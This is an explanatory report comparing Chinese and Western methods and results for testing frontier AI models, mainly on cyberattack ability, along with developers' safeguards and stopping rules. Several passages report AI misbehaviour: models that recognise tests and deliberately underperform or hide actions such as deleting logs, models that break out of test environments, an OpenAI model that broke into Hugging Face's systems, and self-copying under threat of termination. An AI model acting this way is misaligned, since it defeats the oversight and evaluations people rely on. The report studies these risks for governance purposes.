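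The threat models a company covers can depend on which of its documents applies. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework*, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's law and the European code, lists harmful manipulation as a risk the company assesses.

Testers then choose tasks. Multiple-choice questions take the fewest resources, practical exercises take more, and trials with human volunteers take the most but come closest to the real danger. The European code allows the whole range. OpenAI combines automated tests with slower "deep dives" that can involve outside experts.

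According to Zhang and colleagues, the Shanghai framework prescribes two public benchmarks for biology. WMDP-Bio asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench tests research skills such as reading scientific figures and working with laboratory protocols. One of the framework's red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A high score shows that a model knows the relevant biology, but not that a novice with its help would succeed in a laboratory, so the scores are better evidence that a model has crossed a yellow line than a red one.

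Some Chinese testers measure something closer to uplift. CAICT tested 15 code-generating models for a report in November 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, one concern was how often people without professional skills could use a model to produce complete attack code. That is much closer to OpenAI's question about novices than anything in GB/T 45654-2025.

The tasks reveal little unless testers try hard to draw out everything the model can do, a process researchers call elicitation. A model may fail a ten-step task in a plain chat window but complete it once testers give it a command line, a place to keep notes and several attempts. OpenAI's policy calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best tools available. The European code asks developers to match the effort a realistic attacker would make.

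GB/T 45654-2025 takes the opposite approach, leaving the model's trained refusals on and counting a refusal as a success. Chinese officials want tougher tests, but of a different kind. When version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator, said that China urgently needed regular specialist testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails, according to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Testing a guardrail requires attacking it, which is a step towards elicitation, but the test ends once the guardrail breaks, whereas a capability test would go on to measure what the model can do.

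The Shanghai framework's benchmarks don't specify how hard testers should try to elicit a model's capabilities, and the same questions can produce very different scores depending on that effort. Elicitation is especially important for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals and train it further.

Testers also need a baseline to measure uplift. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each specify one, but the European code does not. The Shanghai red line refers to "lowering" barriers, and TC260 writes that AI greatly lowers the technical barrier to cyberattack. Both phrases imply a comparison, but neither specifies the baseline.

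Finally, someone compares the result with the threshold. Small samples make this difficult. If a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 26%. After 100 failures in a row, that upper limit falls to about 3%. Readers can therefore learn very little from a company's report of "no successes" unless it also gives the number of attempts.

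Under the European code, the developer compares the evidence with its own measurable risk tiers and estimates when it will have a model that moves into a higher tier. OpenAI uses its "High" and "Critical" descriptions for the comparison, and the Shanghai framework uses its yellow and red lines. TC260 gives no fixed rule for turning a capability score into one of its grades, even if testers have carried out every earlier step.

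### When the tests happen and who runs them

| Document | When | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Before public launch, and again after important updates | The provider; outside testers and regulators can use the same methods |
| TC260 framework 3.0 | Throughout a system's life | Companies, with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators |
| Shanghai framework | Forecast before training, tests before release, monitoring afterwards | The developer |
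| EU Code of Practice | Before release, with lighter tests at set trigger points | The developer and, in most cases, independent outsiders |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Before a release that might cross a threshold | OpenAI, with outsiders when it thinks a release warrants them |
| US executive order | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees |

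Testing a model only just before release can be too late, because the company may already be using it internally or someone may have stolen it. Under the Shanghai framework, developers predict a model's abilities before training it, using scaling laws that relate performance to the amount of compute and data. Under the European code, developers decide in advance what will trigger further tests during training and use, such as reaching a certain amount of compute or giving a wider group of users access. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of further improvements. China's registration rules cover services open to the public, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before the rules applied.

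The documents also differ on outside testers. Developers that follow the EU code must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as do their own tests, unless the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty in their risk assessment. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

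Chinese texts also provide for outside testing. Li Yangchun, deputy director of an institute at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system that combines companies' self-assessment, third-party verification, and regulators' reviews and spot checks. He also said that testers should adjust the tests' content and scenarios as the technology changes. But his description fits content tests as well as capability tests. An outside laboratory could carefully verify a company's 90% pass rate on a content test without testing whether the model can break into a network.

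The United States has a government test for that ability, but developers can decline it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which the law firm Skadden summarised in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Federal agencies must develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have reached that level.

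A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) described this as a period before broader release. The law firm Pillsbury specifies that the 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, so the public might have to wait longer.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the order gives no specifics on safety testing and that the Commerce Department already runs a voluntary programme of pre-release tests. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic take part.

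China and the United States each have part of a strong testing regime that the other lacks. China can keep an unregistered chatbot from the public, but its registration standard does not require testing whether the model can carry out a cyberattack. The US government is building such a test but cannot require anyone to take it. Because the benchmarks are classified, a Chinese laboratory could not repeat the test on its own models.

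### Whether China is drafting a frontier standard

In January 2025, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards it wanted to write to support its AI Safety Governance Framework. That spring, Concordia AI reported that China's technical standards plans included frontier risks. There is no clear public sign that the plans have yet led to a draft standard requiring dangerous capability evaluations. The committee's July 2026 draft on risk grading deals with applications.

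Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, recommend that China mandate evaluations for catastrophic risk and require frontier developers to maintain safety policies like the Western ones. They argue that this would fit China's existing emergency management system, which has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Setting thresholds and planning safeguards in advance would be part of prevention, and regular capability tests would be part of monitoring.

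They also argue that the numerical limits in GB/T 45654-2025 show that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" standards. That stretches the evidence, because the limits are based on counts of bad answers, not measures of ability. The standard does show that Chinese authorities are willing to prescribe sample sizes, marking methods and pass marks in great detail. The EU Code of Practice and SB 53 leave such details mostly to the developer. If TC260 wrote a standard for frontier risks, it could be more precise than either.

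Chinese companies also have relevant experience. DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud helped draft GB/T 45654-2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but it has not published the results.

### Models that recognise a test

Every method described so far depends on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Organisations in both China and the West have recorded reasons to doubt that models do. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework includes cases of models that performed worse or hid their actions once they recognised a test. Anthropic has reported, in the system cards it publishes with its models, that some of them say they suspect they are being tested.

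If a model recognises that it is being tested, the results can be misleading about what it can do as well as how it chooses to behave. Suppose a model can complete a cyberattack in 60% of attempts, but it recognises 80% of tests and fails those on purpose. Testers would see it succeed only 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6) and might place it below a threshold that its true success rate easily exceeds.

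Suppose a model would delete its own activity logs in 10% of real jobs, but never when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspected this in 95% of tests, it would delete the logs in 0.5% of them. Someone who ran 100 tests would have about a 60% chance of seeing no deletions.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still act exactly as it would have otherwise. But the more often a model suspects this, the weaker the evidence that its good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use.

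The content tests in GB/T 45654-2025 are vulnerable to the same problem. Updating the question bank every month makes it harder for a provider to train a model on the answers, but it does not help if the model can distinguish test questions from ordinary ones by their style.

Under the European code, developers must try to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, including by deliberately underperforming. They can briefly train the model on the test tasks to see whether a hidden ability appears, or make the tests look more like ordinary work. Realistic tests of agents can also be dangerous, because they require working tools and perhaps a network connection. TC260 cites research and tests in which advanced models completed simulated attacks by themselves, broke out of the test environment and connected to outside networks.

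Nobody has yet settled how models should be tested. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes safety testing as increasingly difficult. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda published in July, lists assessing loss-of-control risk and secure infrastructure for evaluations as priorities. If laboratories in two countries repeated each other's tests, they would catch careless work and some dishonest reporting, but they would miss a model that recognised it was being tested both times, because both laboratories would get the same reassuring result.

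## What the same kinds of test found on Chinese and Western models

Testers in China, Britain and the United States share some benchmarks and software, and several have tested the same Chinese models. Cyberattack is the area with the most results to compare. The testers broadly agree that the leading American models are ahead in long, complicated break-ins, but they differ on how far ahead. The government testers do not judge whether a model has crossed a limit.

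### The Shanghai report of July 2025

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its own framework to 18 models. Eight were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The lab tested the models in seven areas of risk and placed the results in the framework's green, yellow and red zones.

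| Risk area | Where the models fell |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Researchers could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
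| Collusion between agents | No zone |

No model reached the red zone. The researchers did not assign collusion a zone because they thought nobody could judge it from a model's abilities alone. For biology and chemistry, they tested knowledge, refusals and the ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and they wanted more detailed threat modelling before making a firmer claim.

Much of the test material was Western. The researchers ran their first cyber test with Inspect, a free testing toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), using 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from a set called CyBench. In each puzzle, a model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text, called a flag. The model got one run per puzzle, with at most 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer.

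DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, ranked first, solving 10 of the 40 puzzles (25%). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini each solved nine (22.5%).

The second cyber test, PACEBench, gave the opposite result. The laboratory designed its 15 scenarios to resemble real attacks more closely. Nine involve a single known software flaw each, three present several machines at once, one requires a chain of break-ins that each open the way to the next, and two put a firewall in front of the target. Models had up to 150 steps and five attempts at each scenario. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7%, o4-mini 38.3% and DeepSeek-R1 13.3%. All five closed models beat all 13 open-weight ones.

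The most likely explanation is that the two tests measure different skills. A CyBench puzzle presents one isolated problem, while several PACEBench scenarios require a model to work out which machine is worth attacking and stick to a plan. When PACEBench added harmless machines to a network, many models wasted effort on them, and the open-weight models did worse. No model finished the chain or got past the properly configured firewall.

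Small changes in set-up also had a large effect on scores. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B solved 5% of the CyBench puzzles with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 17.5% with it on. That difference is five times the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and its closest American rivals.

The laboratory turned these results into "safety scores" by subtracting each model's success rate from 100%. Meta's smallest Llama model, which solved nothing, therefore got a perfect score. These scores measure how bad a model is at hacking, not whether it would refuse to help a criminal. They will also fall as models get better at hacking, however good their safeguards become.

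### What changed in the February 2026 version

Version 1.5 of the laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. No DeepSeek model was included. The five Western models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 3 and Grok 4.

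The team expanded PACEBench from 15 scenarios to 32 and revised five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. On the hacking puzzles, models still solved easy and medium tasks quickly but failed those that needed long planning. They also rarely recovered from a first mistake. The newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones.

Some of the new experiments concern behaviour that no developer intends. In one, mixing 1% to 5% flawed data into a model's training was enough to make it dishonest in unrelated subjects. In others, agents picked up unsafe shortcuts from their own stored memories or reused unsafe tools. The researchers also tested whether a model would copy itself to other machines when repeatedly threatened with termination.

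Liu and colleagues also tested countermeasures. One training method reduced the shift in a model's opinions under manipulation by up to 62%, but reminding agents in the prompt to behave safely gave them only superficial protection against picking up bad habits.

The overview table in the 2026 report no longer has a column for risk zones. The 2025 report let readers quickly see where a model stood against the framework's lines, which is what a regulator or a foreign government would want. The 2026 report is more useful to an engineer who wants to reduce a risk, but it makes it harder to check whether a model is acceptable.

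### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI tracks models over time on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It dealt with cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

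The platform's risk index rises with a model's dangerous abilities and falls as its safeguards improve, which avoids the main weakness of the Shanghai safety score. But a model that is excellent at hacking and nearly always refuses could score about the same as a mediocre one that never refuses. If both are open-weight, someone can strip the refusals from the first, making its actual risk far higher than the second's.

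In May 2026, Concordia AI published its first-quarter results under a headline about trends "splitting apart". Safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to its newsletter AI Safety in China. This split is plausible because a developer can train a model to refuse requests for malware and count the refusals. It is much harder to train a model to stop deceiving its testers, or to tell whether the training worked.

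Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August, AI Safety in China reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

These two findings are compatible, because an index of this kind still rises if abilities grow faster than safeguards. New or harder tests may account for part of the jump, since Concordia AI announced it together with a new version of the platform. The threshold also differs from one in a company's policy, because developers haven't promised to do anything when an outside monitor reports that their model has crossed it.

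### What the British and American institutes found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese models. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

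CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97%, close to the 100% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a benchmark of hard hacking puzzles, CAISI used a subset of tasks to estimate V4 Pro's score at 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

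To turn scores on such different tests into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives every model *i* an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its reporting scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

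V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, the method would predict that V4 Pro solves it about 22% of the time. A lag in months is calculated by comparing the Chinese model's score with those of earlier American models and using their release dates, so it depends on how fast the American models were improving as well as on the Chinese model's ability.

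In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June. Its general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards separately from its abilities, and how well they worked depended on how the testers asked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But it never refused when given ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws without an openly criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison.

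The same month, the UK's AISI published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran both models ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it was new.

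AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models it tested in 2025. It treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available to anyone, without safeguards or any way to recall them.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was released on 16 July 2026. They published their first results a week later and updated them on 12 August. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their cyber tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models.

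On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts and averaged only about 15 in the other nine. The best American models had finished all 32 steps in six or seven attempts out of ten.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model receives a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with partial credit for steps such as making the program crash. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20.

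Partial credit can make models look closer than they are, because the last stage is the valuable one for an attacker. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 40.7% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1%, which seem close to K3's 32%. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

### Cyberattack across the testers

The cyber results are the best place to check whether different testers reach the same conclusion, because all of them tested it.

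| Test | Chinese model | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CyBench, 40 puzzles, July 2025 | DeepSeek-R1: 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 22.5% |
| PACEBench, 15 scenarios, July 2025 | DeepSeek-R1: 13.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 41.7% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 32% (estimate) | GPT-5.5: 71% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, July 2026 | GLM-5.2: 39.3% | GPT-5.5: 70.5% |
| The Last Ones, 10 runs, July and August 2026 | Kimi K3: step 17 on average | Best models: step 28.5 on average |
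| ExploitBench, code execution, July and August 2026 | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Best models: 20 of 41 on average |

The tests agree well on how the models rank. The leading American model comes out ahead in every row except the first, where the margin was one puzzle. The Shanghai researchers and the government institutes also both found that Chinese models do relatively well on short, separate tasks and fall further behind in long attacks. British and American testers both placed GLM-5.2 above V4 Pro.

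The order at the top changes more from test to test. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, Anthropic's Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench with 57.2%, well above GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles. Which model counts as the most dangerous therefore depends on which kind of attack matters most.

The closest agreement on absolute level was on GLM-5.2. CAISI and AISI used different tasks, and both found it about equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber skill. Estimates of V4 Pro's lag ranged from about two months on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks to about eight on CAISI's full set, both of which measured general ability. AISI measured only cyber skill and found a lag of about five months on its short tasks and more than seven on the simulated network. The public could get a very different impression of the race depending on which of these figures a politician quotes, even if the quote is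 accurate.

Other differences come from how much work each test allowed a model to do. The Shanghai researchers gave models 30 messages for each CyBench puzzle. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks and 100 million on the simulated network. A model that needs a long time to recover from a mistake could fail the Shanghai test and pass AISI's. Results can also differ slightly on the same benchmark. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench about two weeks before the joint assessment gave it 24%.

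Runs with equal token limits also differ in cost. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times, which would help a great deal if the model had a small chance of success each time, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

The tests also handled safeguards differently. CAISI tested the American models without their outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The Shanghai researchers used the closed models through the companies' ordinary services, where a refusal would have counted as a failure, so their scores for Claude and GPT may be too low. Those models still led PACEBench. The British tests may have the opposite bias, as AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort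 to improve their performance.

The testers' findings differ most on whether any model has crossed a limit. Shanghai AI Laboratory put all 18 models in the green zone for cyberattack in July 2025. A year later, Concordia AI reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on its platform. This may reflect a change in the models more than a difference of opinion. In 2025, no model could complete the laboratory's chain of break-ins, while in 2026 an open-weight Chinese model finished a 32-step attack.

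The British and American institutes compare models with each other but leave it to others to judge whether a model crosses a limit. A careful analyst at OpenAI could argue either that Kimi K3 crosses the Western limits or that it does not. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" after it succeeded in two of ten runs on a test of this kind, and K3 succeeded in one of ten. So few runs barely distinguish the two models, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.25% to about 45%, and two in ten with a rate from 2.5% to about 56%. K3's one success would also be enough to meet the proposed common floor for cyberattack. On the other hand, K3 never achieved code execution on ExploitBench, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

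Chinese models have continued to improve since these tests. In mid-August, Z.ai judged the cyber skills of its next model, GLM-5.3, serious enough to delay releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that the company also published the model's scores on ExploitBench. A month earlier, CAISI had pointed out that Z.ai reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2. Z.ai, in Beijing, and CAISI, a US government agency, now both report ExploitBench results, so each can check the other's.

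### What each tester stands to gain

CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry and administers export controls on advanced chips. The department would welcome a finding that Chinese models lag far behind, since it would suggest that American products are better and the controls are working. But CAISI sensibly chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It also published findings favorable to Chinese developers, including that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when the model worked as an agent.

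Britain has less at stake in the commercial contest, but AISI relies on American companies for access to models without their usual safeguards. Its reports also support the British government's policy of strengthening cyber defences. Neither fact gives AISI an obvious reason to misstate the gap between Chinese and American models, and its estimate of V4 Pro's short-task skills was more favourable to DeepSeek than CAISI's overall figure.

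Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed, and its finding that closed models were better at hacking is convenient for China, where developers mostly publish their models' weights. But the lab also reported that a Chinese model came first on CyBench, and that for most models it could not rule out the yellow zone in biology.

Concordia AI has the most complicated position because it grades models from leading developers and has also worked with a developer. It calls itself an independent social enterprise. In November 2026, it and Z.ai published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a risk framework for open-weight models. Five of the eight contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.ai. Working closely with a developer can give a tester better information, but it also gives the tester a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.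 However, Concordia AI's summer report of sharply rising risk is hard to reconcile with a wish to please the industry.

These interests matter most where nobody from the other side has repeated the tests. The British and American reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no tests for deception or self-replication. The comparison of Chinese and Western models on loss of control therefore rests on work by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which jointly wrote the framework behind the tests.

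## What developers must do when a model reaches a limit

A developer whose model has crossed a limit can make it harder to misuse, make its weights harder to steal, delay its release or stop training it. Chinese and Western documents set out similar safeguards against misuse for models that developers run on their own servers. They agree less about when developers must stop work, and least about models whose weights anyone can download.

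| Document | Safeguards against misuse | Who decides | When work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Filters, access controls, attack tests, bug bounties | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Refusals, monitoring, bans, identity checks | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | No release at "High", and no further development at "Critical", until safeguards are ready |
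| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification | "The appropriate governance function" | When the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| EU Code of Practice | Measures suited to the model's whole life | The developer, subject to the Commission's powers | When the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| Shanghai framework, version 2.0 | Identity checks, limits on inputs and outputs, oversight of use | The developer | The red zone can bring limits on development or release |
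| TC260 framework 3.0 | Countermeasures matched to the grade of risk | Developers, service providers and users, alongside regulators | No test result triggers a halt by itself |

### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI's policy and the Shanghai framework describe very similar safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives examples of measures for a model at the "High" level: training it to refuse, using other models to watch for harmful requests, blocking those requests, banning accounts and checking users' identities. According to Tse and colleagues, the Shanghai framework deals with yellow-zone risks through identity checks on users, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how customers deploy it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) add bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways around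 the safeguards. A company that had built the safeguards in one of these documents would already have most of those in the others.

The Western companies ask for more evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI's staff identify each way the harm could happen, then choose a safeguard for it, a way to measure that safeguard, and the result it must reach. For any model at a critical level, Google requires a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic no longer lists the exact controls that future models will need and instead asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

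Western policies also require some safeguards before a company releases a model. OpenAI must protect against misbehaviour by any model rated "High" for cyberattack before its staff use that model on a large scale. Google has a similar rule for risky internal uses of models that might undermine human control. TC260's fifth principle is also to keep AI under human control at all times, but TC260 does not tie it to a test result.

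### Protecting the weights

Stelling and colleagues classify security against theft of model weights as "containment", separate from the "deployment" measures that prevent misuse. Containment matters because a thief who has the weights can bypass nearly all other safeguards.

Google and Anthropic both describe security using a scale from RAND, an American think tank. Each higher level is meant to stop stronger attackers. For models that cross its weapons, cyberattack or manipulation thresholds, Google recommends "level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It reasons that the people who would gain most from help with a biological weapon are unlikely to be able to steal a model, and that defenders could adapt to a stolen hacking model. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research and level 4 for one that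 can replace whole research teams.

Anthropic also recommends roughly level 4 for automated AI research. Unlike Google, it recommends the same level for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to create a new biological weapon. Neither company promises to reach level 4 on its own. Google writes that the whole field must adopt it, and Anthropic includes it in its recommendations for the industry.

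OpenAI requires specific practices rather than security levels, including limiting access to staff who need it, isolating workloads, monitoring around the clock and bringing in outside auditors. Under the EU Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, developers state which attackers they intend to stop and then adopt measures to stop them, including protection for "unreleased model weights". If a company publishes its weights, theft is a concern only until release.

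### Who decides, and when work stops

None of the three company policies requires an outsider to approve a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate. If their case depends heavily on other companies' models being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

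Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a Substack newsletter, calls the new governance section thin and criticises Google's reliance on its own judgement.

OpenAI has the plainest rule on stopping. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. Under the European code, a developer may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Google's rule for misuse is looser. A model that crosses the biological threshold needs safeguards before the public can use it, but Google can keep training it and using it internally if the weights are secure enough.

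Anthropic's position has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It now promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at the same level has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures match theirs.

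Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research. They therefore wouldn't cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, although that model would get safeguards. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The Shanghai rule does not depend on what competitors do. In the 2025 version, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, crossing a red line "can trigger" restrictions on further development or public release. The companion framework for open-weight models, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, is firmer and requires the developer to suspend or postpone the release until it has evaluated the model again. On paper, that rule is stricter than Anthropic's policy, but neither framework commits a Chinese developer that has not adopted it.

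### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing in summer 2026, was the first to reach the company's highest level. In July, a different OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its training environments.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber skill in Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the largest planned training run was on hold and that many of Astra's other workloads were still paused. Automated monitors now checked the model's internal activity as it produced each token. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could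 not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needed.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was "Critical". In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers.

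OpenAI's evidence was encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other filters had to catch the remaining 8.5%. Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of traps modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, while Astra never did.

It is harder to settle whether OpenAI followed its own rule. It slowed down at considerable cost and applied stricter controls during development, as the policy requires. But the policy also called for a halt until the company had specified a "Critical" standard, and the 2025 text contains none. OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra in August, when it already suspected that the model was at the Critical level. It formally declared the threshold crossed only once it considered the safeguards ready, so the halt never had to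 take full effect.

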